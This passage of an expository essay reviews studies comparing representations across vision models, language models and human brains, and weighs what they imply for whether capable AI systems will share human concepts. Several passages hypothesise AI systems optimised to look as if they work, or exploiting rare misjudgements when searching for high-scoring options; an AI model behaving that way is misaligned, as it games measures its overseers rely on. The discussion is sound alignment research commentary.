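The second experiment compared vision models with language models that had not been trained on images. In each comparison, Huh and colleagues gave the vision model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. Each item therefore had two lists of ten neighbours, one based on the picture and the other on its caption. The researchers scored every pairing of a vision-model layer with a language-model layer and kept the highest score.

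Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours more similar to those of the vision models, and better vision models also matched the language models more closely. More detailed captions made the match closer still. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

However, the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models agreed on an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. That is about 16 times what chance would give, but still far from a shared representation. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

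The CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, matched the language models best in these results, but the match got worse after further training to classify images from a large version of ImageNet. Such training usually improves ImageNet accuracy, so the models apparently moved away from the supposedly shared representation while getting better at the standard task. All the networks that Linsley, Feng and Serre took from the TIMM library had finished their training in a similar way. The evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that the hypothesis could be true even if models become less humanlike as their ImageNet accuracy rises.

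### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence.

The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell bananas from fire engines can use colour, shape or size. If it also has to tell strawberries from fire engines, colour is no longer enough, and if it has to judge ripeness too, it can't ignore colour. Each new task rules out some representations, so models that do many tasks have fewer ways to differ.

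Capacity may also matter. A larger network can represent a wider range of functions, so if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it. Two small networks might each learn a different approximation of it.

Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, and that this bias becomes stronger as networks grow. Without this bias, larger networks could become less alike, because they can fit the same data in more complicated ways.

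The argument from tasks gives little reason to expect convergence when only ImageNet accuracy rises. The task is still to sort images into the same 1,000 classes, and the last few points of accuracy may come from cues that work only on ImageNet's photographs. Huh and colleagues themselves limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and note that a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

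They also offer a mathematical account of where the convergence leads. Some self-supervised networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. For such a network, the ideal similarity between observations a and b is

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur together. Suppose strawberries, cream and fire engines each appear in 1% of scenes. If they were independent, any two would appear together in 0.01% of scenes. If strawberries and cream appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. If strawberries and fire engines appear together in 0.001%, the ratio is 0.1 and the logarithm is −2.3. A network that learned from pictures and one that learned from text would arrive at the same similarities if the same things occurred together equally often in both.

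This proof assumes that every kind of observation records the world completely, so that each event has exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues accept that real data don't meet this assumption. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to see one. They suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

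### What the hypothesis says about brains

Huh and colleagues also claim that models are increasingly aligning with brains. They argue that this happens because both need to extract the structure of images, sounds and text efficiently. They ran no new brain experiments and relied on earlier work, including the 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues. They also cite a 2018 study that introduced BAPPS, a set of people's judgements of distorted image patches, and tested how well networks match them. Kumar and colleagues later found that more accurate networks agree less with people on BAPPS.

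Models might also resemble people simply because researchers choose humanlike designs. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as people do. If they keep the designs that behave like people, models will converge on humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are.

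Width, the number of units in a layer, can raise the similarity score between two unrelated networks. Suppose two networks have unrelated random activity, with 8,192 units each, and a researcher shows them 1,024 images. With so many units, the random patterns for any two images are almost completely dissimilar, so both networks produce nearly the same table of similarities between images, in which each image resembles only itself. CKA compares these tables, so it gives the two networks a high score. The effect grows with the number of units relative to the number of images. It is much weaker for mutual nearest neighbours, whose chance level depends only on the length of the neighbour lists and the number of images.

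The other is depth, because reporting the best match among many layers favours deeper models, as it does with Brain-Score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by luck, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They keep the first model's images in order and randomly reassign the second model's, so that a strawberry in one model might correspond to a bus in the other. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this 200 times, add the real score to the list, and find the value that marks the top 5%. If that threshold is τ, the calibrated score is

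(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.20 with a threshold of 0.05, and a large pair scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25. The raw scores favour the large pair, but the calibrated scores are 0.16 and 0.07. When researchers report the best of many layers, each shuffle has to include the same search, so that the threshold reflects the best match that chance would produce.

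They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They found the same difference between the two measures when they compared video models with language models, although with nearest neighbours the trend appeared only for the two larger sizes of video model.

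Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to which, but not on the overall layout of their representations. Even among close neighbours, the models did not agree on the distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The paper says it "refines rather than refutes" the earlier Platonic one, since two models with the same layout would also have the same neighbours. The trend in CKA is much weaker after calibration, but the correlation is still 0.45, so the trend may not have disappeared.

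### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The weaker result for CKA might come from either difference.

To separate them, You and colleagues built a global measure. They treated the 1,024 items as points and joined them all into a tree of 1,023 links with the shortest possible total length. They did this for both models and calculated the share of links that appear in both trees. Like the neighbour lists, this share depends only on which items are linked, not on how long the links are.

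On the same Wikipedia data, again with 204 pairs of models, both measures showed significant similarity for every pair after calibration. Both generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then required the models to agree on distances too. Each shared link counts in full if its length is the same in both models, after rescaling, and counts less as the lengths diverge:

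weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here τ sets how strict the test is and is a different quantity from the threshold above. If one model's distance is 10% longer than the other's, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. Across the model pairs, the local score kept on average 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and 5.8% at τ = 0.01. The global score fell slightly faster, to 83%, 35% and 5.5%. The rise in scores with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative because a stricter test always lowers the scores themselves.

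Both papers thus find that better models agree more about which items go together, but not about the exact distances between them. They disagree about whether the agreement is only local. The evidence from You and colleagues that it is not seems weaker than the correlation of 0.968 suggests, because the shortest tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the tree's links therefore join nearest neighbours, so a measure based on the tree will tend to rise and fall with one based on neighbour lists. As You and colleagues note, their tree also captures only one form of global structure.

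### Shared attributes

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) try to explain why models would agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They start from the idea that a representation is approximately a sum of a few directions, each standing for an attribute. A strawberry's representation might be the sum of the directions for "red", "fruit", "small" and "edible". They propose that models agree on which objects have which attributes, but differ in the directions they use and the weight they give each attribute.

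A strawberry and a raspberry share all four of these attributes, while a strawberry and a fire engine share only "red". As long as no single attribute has an enormous weight, the raspberry will be close to the strawberry in every model and the fire engine will be further away. Objects will therefore have the same neighbours across models, but the distances between them will differ.

To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from image, text, image-text and language models. These small networks learn to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a set of 16,384. The rewritten representations usually shared more nearest neighbours than the originals did, especially between models of different kinds. Subtracting each model's average representation also made the models more alike. Text models agreed more about common English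 words than about rare ones, as expected if models represent things less accurately when they have seen fewer examples.

Bangachev and colleagues dispute parts of both earlier accounts. They argue that Huh and colleagues' formula for the ideal similarity need not give the same result for different training sets, since things that often occur together in pictures may not do so in text. The formula also covers billions of observations, which a representation of at most a few thousand numbers may not be able to capture. Gröger and colleagues treat the effect of width as an artefact, but Bangachev and colleagues think wider models may really be more alike, because with more units the attribute directions can interfere less with each other. Both could be right, since shuffling would remove the part of the effect due to chance and leave any real part.

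The experiments did not include people, and they tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. But the account fits the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, who fitted linear probes to networks and found that many had the information needed to judge similarity as people do but weighted it differently.

### Two models and a person

None of these results shows how similar the models are to people. A system's similarity scores for every pair of 1,000 images form a list of 499,500 numbers. This list can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and the similarity of two systems is the cosine of the angle between their arrows.

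Now suppose two early models each have a similarity of 0.6 with people but only 0.3 with each other. Later versions have a similarity of 0.9 with each other but only 0.5 with people. The models have converged and both have moved away from people. To check that such arrows can exist, it is enough to find some, and three dimensions suffice:

| System | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
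| People | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Early model A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Early model B | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Later model A | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Later model B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Each arrow has length 1, apart from rounding, so the similarity of two systems is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The similarity between the early models is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.08), or about 0.3, and between the later ones it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.75, or about 0.9. Similarity with people is the first entry, which fell from 0.6 to 0.5.

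Direction 1 is what the models share with people. Direction 2 could be a tendency to find pictures alike if they have similar backgrounds. Early on, only model A had this tendency, but later both did. In general, if each model has similarity s with people, then

similarity between the models = s² + (1 − s²) × r

where r is the similarity between the parts of the two models that people do not share. In the example, r rises from about −0.09 to 0.87. The models converged entirely because their nonhuman parts became alike.

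In Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 comparison, CORnet-S and ResNet-50 made mistakes that were far more like each other's than like people's. Networks trained on the same labeled photographs can learn the same shortcuts. But the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with individual people about as often as with each other.

The formula also limits how different two humanlike models can be. If each has a similarity of 0.9 with people, their similarity with each other must be at least 0.62, because r can't go below −1. But models can be similar to each other without being similar to people. Even if two models become identical, it follows only that they are equally similar to people.

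The Platonic Representation Hypothesis adds that models are converging on a shared representation of reality, and that people's representations approximate it too. Even if that is right, models could become less humanlike as they improve. Suppose people's representations have a similarity of 0.6 with the shared one. A model that reaches the shared representation will also have a similarity of 0.6 with people, and if its similarity with them was 0.7 at an earlier stage, its last improvements made it less humanlike. So whether convergence brings models closer to people depends on how close people are to the shared representation, and experiments that compare models only with each other can't measure that.

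### Is the shared part the human part?

A better test is to separate what models have in common from what is peculiar to each one and compare both with the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, did this for more than 200,000 dimensions. Each dimension is a combination of units in one layer, calculated so that it doesn't overlap with the layer's other dimensions. For each one, they measured how well the activity of other networks could predict it, which they call its universality, and how well eight people's fMRI responses to 872 photographs could predict it.

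They did this separately for three sets of trained networks: 20 copies of a ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. In each set, most dimensions were specific to one network and unrelated to the brain. A small number were highly universal, and brain activity predicted these best. The rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.61 to 0.68. Few dimensions were shared with the brain but not with other networks.

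Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and compared it with the visual cortex using RSA, which compares tables of image similarities. The scores fell little or not at all, and for the trained networks they rose slightly on average. In the second-to-last layers, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as people, sports, animals and food, while the 100 least universal showed no such pattern.

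These results suggest that the human part, direction 1 in the example above, is a large share of what trained networks have in common. They would also explain why very different networks predict the brain about equally well. But the method probably understates how many dimensions matter, for two reasons. First, universal dimensions tend to be those that vary most across images, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that such dimensions dominate RSA scores. When Chen and Bonner controlled for how much each dimension varied relative to the others in its layer, the correlations between universality and similarity to the brain fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Second, fMRI is coarse, so some dimensions that seemed unrelated to the brain may correspond to patterns of brain activity that a scanner can't pick up.

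Universality also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained a set of networks to count the red pixels in an image, the red-pixel count would be universal in that set but have little to do with the brain. They found a real case in 20 untrained networks, which had some universal dimensions because natural images produce similar patterns in any network with random filters. These dimensions were much less like the brain than the universal dimensions of trained networks. A shortcut that many highly accurate networks had learned would also show up as a shared dimension without a counterpart in people.

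The trained networks in this study had few dimensions that they shared with each other but not with people. However, Chen and Bonner did not compare networks by accuracy, so their results don't show whether such dimensions become more common among the most accurate classifiers. The study does show that if the most accurate networks are less humanlike, they must either lose some of the universal dimensions or give them less weight.

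### Language models and the visual cortex

If text and images lead to the same representation, a model trained only on text should have something in common with the parts of the brain that process images. Earlier studies that Chen and Bonner cite support this. They found that language models' representations of object names or scene captions predicted how high-level areas of the visual cortex respond to the pictures. Chen and Bonner also compared the similarities between 73,000 photographs with the similarities between their captions according to a language model. The correlation was 0.37 when they measured image similarity using the 100 most universal dimensions, and 0 when they used the 100 least universal.

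The match between language models and the visual cortex is some of the best evidence that the convergence includes people, since a text model has no pixels to learn visual shortcuts from. But people wrote both the captions and the language models' training text. A caption mentions what a person thought worth mentioning, such as the child and the dog but not the texture of the carpet. The match may therefore show that text carries human categories, rather than that any good learner would find the same categories in the world.

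It also reveals little about ImageNet accuracy. Vision models could match the visual cortex less and less as they improve, while language models continue to match it. The fall in CLIP's similarity to language models after ImageNet training would fit this pattern, though Huh and colleagues did not compare those models with brains.

### Universality and accuracy

A larger study did include accuracy. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs from THINGS. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs and broke the resulting table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. For example, one dimension might have high scores for animals and another for red things. The researchers then matched each model's dimensions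 one to one with those of every other model and measured how often each dimension reappeared.

The most universal dimensions reflected what objects are. People who rated a sample of 1,059 dimensions found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones, compared with only 4% of the most universal. The less universal dimensions that did make sense tended to reflect visual properties such as colour or texture.

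Models with more universal dimensions also matched primates better. A model's average universality correlated at 0.74 with how well it predicted macaque IT and at 0.76 with how well it matched people's odd-one-out choices. When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more and a less universal half, the more universal half did better on both measures. On the odd-one-out task, it matched people 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Because people's own choices vary, the best possible score is about 67%, so even the more universal half is a rather incomplete account of human similarity judgements.

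A group of weak models may account for some of these correlations. The 162 models included 25 ResNet-50s, each trained on a different task, such as estimating depth or removing noise, using the same indoor scenes. All 25 had low universality, and Höfling and colleagues found that models of this kind match the human visual cortex worse than others do. Such a group would produce a correlation between universality and similarity to the brain even if good object classifiers showed none.

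Universality was unrelated to the number of parameters or to ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation −0.04 across the 101 models for which Mahner and colleagues had accuracies). This conflicts with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as applied to vision, which predicts that more competent models share more with other models. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Huh and colleagues measured competence on 19 tasks and compared neighbours, while Mahner and colleagues used accuracy on one task and compared dimensions. Restricting the sample to ImageNet classifiers also leaves out many of the weak models that made the trend visible in the 2024 experiment.

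The result does not support a steady decline either. If universal dimensions are the humanlike ones, and accuracy does not change how universal a model's dimensions are, then accuracy alone should not make models less humanlike. But the correlation over the whole accuracy range could be close to zero even if universality rose up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 70% and then fell, as Linsley, Feng and Serre reported for IT prediction.

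The dimensions peculiar to each model also influenced its similarity judgements as much as the universal ones did. This is compatible with Chen and Bonner's finding that ten universal dimensions are enough to match the brain, because Mahner and colleagues measured how many dimensions it takes to reproduce a network's own similarities. A network can therefore change a great deal, in ways that neither people nor other networks share, while its similarity to the brain under RSA stays about the same.

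## What does this imply for expecting shared concepts in more capable systems?

Some researchers who worry about the safety of advanced AI hope that such systems will use concepts people already have, and they cite comparisons between models and brains as evidence. A hospital's instruction to keep patients safe, for example, works only if the system has concepts of patients and safety close to the staff's and acts on them. In this debate, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue what people want rather than measured agreement with human vision, and a model could agree closely with human vision without doing what people want.

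### Natural abstractions and "alignment by default"

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who publishes mostly on the forum LessWrong, made the hopeful argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He treats an abstraction as a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to someone across the field, because such details are lost in the air between them, but the tree's height and species might. Any system that has to predict the world without tracking every molecule would therefore benefit from something like our concept "tree", and Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions. He points out that some networks trained without labels contain a single unit, or a simple combination of a few units, that responds to trees.

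In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth splits the idea into three claims: the physical world allows such compact summaries, these summaries are the concepts people use, and many different kinds of mind learn them. Comparing networks with each other gives evidence about the third claim, and comparing them with people and monkeys gives evidence about the second.

Wentworth also asked whether human values might be a natural abstraction. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. Developers would then train such a system on human feedback, which is only a rough guide to what people want. The system could score well by using its existing representation of human values, and might never learn the quirks of the feedback. Wentworth gave this outcome a 10–20% chance, assuming the representation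 exists. He put the whole path at about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run. He has since become less sure that human values are a natural abstraction, but he remains fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are.

Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions vision networks share are also the most brainlike. A LessWrong post called their study "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. But a review on the same forum, *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations*, found only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems converge naturally.

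### From convergence to shared concepts

To get from these studies to a system that people can instruct, one needs four steps:

1. Capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways.
2. What they share with each other, they also share with people.
3. The shared part contains distinct concepts that people can point to, with boundaries in roughly the same places.
4. The system uses those concepts when it decides what to do.

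Gröger et al. and You et al. found that better models agree more about which items are close together but not about how close they are. Agreement about which items are close may be enough for sharing concepts. Two systems that share the concept "mug" both have to place mugs near other mugs, but it hardly matters if one places teapots twice as far away as the other does. Distances matter in borderline cases, such as when a system has to treat a wide cup without a handle as either a mug or a bowl.

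In the comments on his project post, Wentworth argues that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. If so, anyone who points close enough to one concept has picked out that concept and no other. His evidence is that people can work out what someone else means by a word from a modest number of examples, which would be impossible if the word could stand for any of a vast number of nearly identical concepts.

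However, even people, whose brains are nearly alike, don't always share concepts. A commenter on the same post accepted that useful abstractions exist but doubted that each situation has a unique set, since different cultures and scientific schools describe the same things differently. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian sailors, who judge their progress between two islands by tracking a third island, which may be imaginary, against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, while the sailors had great trouble with maps drawn from above.

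The vision evidence on boundaries supports those who doubt that more capable systems will share human concepts. The robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with people clearly less often than people agreed with each other, although images like the ones they used might be very rare in ordinary use.

Chen and Bonner's study is the best evidence that networks also share with people what they share with each other. But people took the photographs, chose the categories and wrote the captions, so the agreement might come from the training data. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), another LessWrong post, uses an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both needed to swim fast, but squid, which hunt in the same water, have a very different shape because they have no backbone. Similarly, networks that learn from similar data under similar pressures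 may reach similar concepts, and a system built or trained differently may not. Raugel and colleagues' results fit this account, since their network matched the brain less well when it learned from satellite or cell images instead of everyday photographs.

### The argument from divergence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects advanced systems to think in concepts very unlike ours. In 2022 he called such an AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement about AI to this point. If human concepts can't be translated faithfully into a system's internal ones, the system can't reliably follow instructions, because it has no good equivalent for what the words mean. Researchers who inspect the system's workings would likewise have trouble translating its concepts into human ones.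 Wentworth agrees that the outlook would be terrible in that case, but he gives only a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

The vision studies seem to show a trend that supports Yudkowsky. If networks predict IT cortex less well and rely less on the parts of an image that people use as they improve, the next generation should be even less humanlike.

That forecast goes well beyond the evidence. Most of the measures in these studies level off, which is no reason to expect a fall. Agreement on feature importance maps and on distorted images does seem to fall, but the maps depend heavily on the method used to calculate them, and the fall on distorted images is small. ImageNet accuracy can't rise above 100%, and the best networks already match people on it, so future systems will improve mainly at things it doesn't test. A trend plotted against ImageNet accuracy can't forecast the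 effect of, for example, better planning.

In a reply to Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts for predicting the natural world, such as "electron", to match ours to a noticeable extent. He expected larger differences in concepts for acting on the world, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on what a human mind finds hard, and a system that doesn't experience effort might have no such concept. He puts human values in this last group. The vision studies use photographs of things like dogs and strawberries, where he expects the most agreement, so finding that models and people agree on them would hardly count against his prediction.

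Commenters replied that a system that predicts human behaviour well has to represent what goes on inside people, since their behaviour depends on it. Lucius Bushnaq compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. This seems a good reason to expect a capable system to have a concept of human values, but it doesn't show that the system would care about them.

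### ImageNet accuracy as a measure of capability

A network's ImageNet score measures how often its answer matches the label, so a network can raise its score by learning the labellers' habits as well as by seeing better. Suppose that 10% of the photographs show two objects, both among the 1,000 classes, and that each label names only one of them. A network that recognises everything perfectly but has to guess which object the label names would score 95%. An equally good network that has also learned the labellers' habits, for example that they usually name the laptop and not the mug beside it, might guess correctly 80% of the time and score 98%.

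Wentworth had a similar worry about training on human feedback. He thought the feedback would have to be good enough for the system to benefit from using the human concept, but too poor for it to work out how people produced the feedback. He wasn't sure any data would meet both conditions. If the most accurate ImageNet networks have learned labellers' habits, they may have had enough labels to learn how people labelled the images as well as what the images show.

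But nobody has shown that this explains the divergence. When Linsley and colleagues graded networks on corrected labels, agreement with people still fell as accuracy rose, but the networks had been trained on the original labels. The human accuracy range in that comparison came from a year-long experiment in which five people classified 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

A second reason to distrust ImageNet accuracy as a proxy for capability is that training for ImageNet can undo some of the convergence that the hopeful argument depends on, as it did in the CLIP models that Huh and colleagues tested. If the last few points of accuracy come from such specialised training, the divergence results are about networks specialised for classifying photographs, and are weaker evidence about systems that improve at many tasks at once.

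### Systems that learn from language

Most of the systems people worry about learn largely from text, and the evidence for them looks more hopeful. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2026) compares 630 language and vision models, ranging from 1.33 million to 72 billion parameters, with fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. Better models matched the brain more closely, and the correlation between performance and brain match was 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models.

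The vision result is consistent with a plateau among the best networks. With models this varied, a strong rise in scores among the weak ones could produce a correlation of 0.53 even if scores among the strongest were flat or falling slightly. The language result is harder to explain this way, but the scans came from people viewing pictures, so the result shows that better language models capture more of the meaning of a scene, not that they process sentences as people do.

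*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment* (2026) studies language and speech models. During training, the language models' ability to predict brain activity grew along with their linguistic ability. The layers that predicted brain activity best had the highest intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe a layer's activity. The paper attributes the match to these layers' abstract representation of meaning, not to the models' training in predicting the next word.

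These results suggest that the vision findings may not apply to language-trained systems, probably because those systems learn from text that already uses human concepts. Training a model to predict what a person will write about a "friend" or a "promise" strongly favors learning what people mean by those words, whereas a vision network can often sort photographs of dogs by the texture of their fur.

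That advantage could shrink as developers rely less on human text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many ways to do a task and keeps the ones that score well. If a nonhuman concept helps a system pass more tests of its code, this training will favour the concept. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this worry about concepts of goodness. The Claude Opus 3 language model has persuaded some people that training can find a general concept of good, but the post warns that such a concept might match ours in many ordinary cases and differ from it under heavy optimisation.

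Training on text and images together doesn't guarantee humanlike judgement either. Athreya and Malladi found that a few frontier models made errors on silhouettes that resembled people's errors as closely as people's resemble each other's. But the best of them on that test, Claude Opus 4.6, barely beat a trivial strategy at picking the odd one out among object photographs.

### Concepts that a probe can find and concepts that a system uses

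A linear probe can show that a concept is recoverable from a network's activity, but not that the network uses the concept. Suppose a machine packs parcels and wraps some of them in padding, and its representation has one unit for "fragile" and one for "small". Most of the fragile things in its training were small, so it learned to wrap anything for which 0.2 × fragile + 1 × small is above 0.5. It therefore leaves large fragile things unwrapped, even though a probe could recover "fragile" from its activity.

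| Item | Fragile unit | Small unit | Score | Wrapped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Rubber ball | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Large mirror | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| Duvet | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A probe could identify the fragile items without error from the machine's internal representations, even though the machine pads parcels only if they are small, and so pads a rubber ball and leaves a mirror bare. Its behaviour will look right as long as nearly all the fragile parcels are small.

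To find out which concept determines the machine's decisions, researchers have to change its units and see how its behavior changes. If they switch on the fragile unit for the duvet, the score rises only to 0.2 and the machine doesn't wrap it, but if they switch on the small unit instead, it does. Most results on human concepts in vision networks come from probes, which give evidence about what a network contains. Results from training with human data, such as the neural harmonizer, are more relevant to what a network uses, because that training also changed the network's decisions.

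Wentworth makes a similar distinction. Someone could predict everything a person did from a perfect simulation of every molecule in them, so in that sense the simulation would contain the person's values. But nobody could point to the values in it and tell a machine to pursue them. He expects this to be easier with trained networks, because their concepts should be simple to pick out. But he notes that researchers don't know what kind of thing a representation of human values would be, so they might not recognise one if they found it.

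Wentworth and Yudkowsky mostly agree about whether training will make a system act on a shared concept. Yudkowsky doubts that current methods can reliably point a system at any chosen goal, even if the system has the right concept, and he suspects that much of their disagreement lies here. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either. One of his hopes is that researchers will find the part of a system that searches for plans and aim it at a concept they choose. So even if every comparison in this literature had shown perfect convergence, neither would expect a capable system to be safe for that reason alone.

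### Why a high average can hide a missing concept

Suppose a hospital wants a system to watch its wards and call a nurse if a patient is unconscious rather than asleep. The hospital compares two systems on 10,000 questions about photographs, using people's answers as the standard. Only 20 of the questions involve telling unconscious people from sleeping ones.

| System | Agreement on the other 9,980 | Agreement on the 20 | Overall |
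|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% (9,481) | 95% (19) | 95.0% |
| B | 96% (9,581) | 50% (10) | 95.9% |

System B has the better average, so the hospital might choose it. But every alert on the ward depends on whether a patient is unconscious, and B is no better than chance at detecting that. A developer who changed a system from A to B could also see the average rise and conclude that its concepts had become more humanlike.

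Asking B 200 questions about unconscious and sleeping people would easily expose it, but somebody has to think of asking them. Most research on conceptual similarity uses the THINGS photographs, which show objects, so it tells us little about states such as being unconscious, let alone about concepts such as consent. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that agreement varied a lot from one concept to another even among objects.

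Rare disagreements matter more when a system searches for the best option. Suppose its concept of a safe toy matches people's for 99.9% of a million possible designs. A design picked at random has only a 0.1% chance of being one the system misjudges. But if the system picks the design that scores highest on its own concept of safety, it may well choose one of the 1,000 it misjudges, because an error can produce a very high score.

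Vision researchers know this problem from adversarial examples, such as a slightly altered picture of an apple that a network mistakes for a toaster. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a partial remedy by Fort and colleagues, who gave networks each image at several resolutions at once and required their answers to agree. To fool these networks, an attacker had to make changes that people could also recognise. For example, to turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. So the networks could learn more humanlike concepts from ordinary images, but only with the right constraint.

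### What targeted training does to the argument

The neural harmonizer and AligNet made networks agree much better with people, usually with no loss of accuracy. This is the best argument for still expecting shared concepts despite the divergence results. If networks became less humanlike because human strategies were worse, making them more humanlike should have reduced their accuracy. It apparently didn't, at least at the accuracies tested, so developers who want humanlike concepts can probably have them.

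Sceptics can reply that the need for such training is the problem. Proponents of alignment by default hoped that agreement would come without special effort, but Linsley and colleagues conclude that further improvements "will not come for free from internet data". People made the maps and similarity judgements for visible objects, where a humanlike answer is fairly easy to define. Nobody has comparable data for most concepts that matter in decisions about people. Training on a measure of agreement could also produce a system that does well on the measure but differs from people elsewhere. In 2020, Wentworth already expected the main failure to be a system optimised to look as if it worked.

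This reply is weaker if training on one kind of human data also improves agreement with other kinds. The harmonized networks weren't trained on brain data, but they predicted IT neurons better. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment* reports something similar for language and speech models, whose representations gained semantic content when researchers trained them to predict brain activity. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes "brain-tuning", which uses brain recordings from people listening to an audiobook or watching a film. These recordings reflect perception, language and memory together, so researchers don't have to list the relevant concepts beforehand. But this work is recent, and it aims to build better models for neuroscience, not safer AI systems.

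Linsley and colleagues also suggest reducing the need for human data by training networks on experience more like a growing child's, such as moving through realistic three-dimensional scenes and seeing objects from many angles. If this worked, humanlike vision would come from the right kind of experience rather than from people marking up photographs. Smaller attempts have had mixed results so far, and Linsley and colleagues expect that finding out whether the approach works will take far more computation.

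### What to expect from the next models

Someone who believes in natural abstractions should expect the next generation of language-trained systems to handle ordinary concepts much as people do, and to predict human brain activity at least as well as current ones. They should not expect better image classification to further improve predictions of IT neurons, or expect a concept to guide a system's behaviour just because a probe can find it. They should also be a little worried by frontier models' odd-one-out results, since older and far less capable vision networks match people about as well or better.

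Someone who expects alien concepts should predict that agreement between systems and people on familiar objects will stay roughly flat as systems become more capable, because that is what most of the evidence shows. They should look for differences from human concepts in rare concepts, in concepts about actions and values, in systems that search hard for high-scoring options, and in systems that learn more from trial and error than from human text. If new systems began to agree with people on images like those of Reznik and colleagues about as often as people agree with each other, without being trained to, that would count heavily against this view.

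Researchers could test both views by measuring, over several generations of models, how well each model agrees with people by default and after a probe has reweighted its representation. If the default score caught up with the probed score as models improved, more capable systems would be using human concepts without help. If only the probed score rose, Wentworth would be right that the concepts are there, and Yudkowsky would be right to doubt that having them is enough. Researchers outside the AI companies can't run this test on the most capable closed models because they can't access the models' internal activity.
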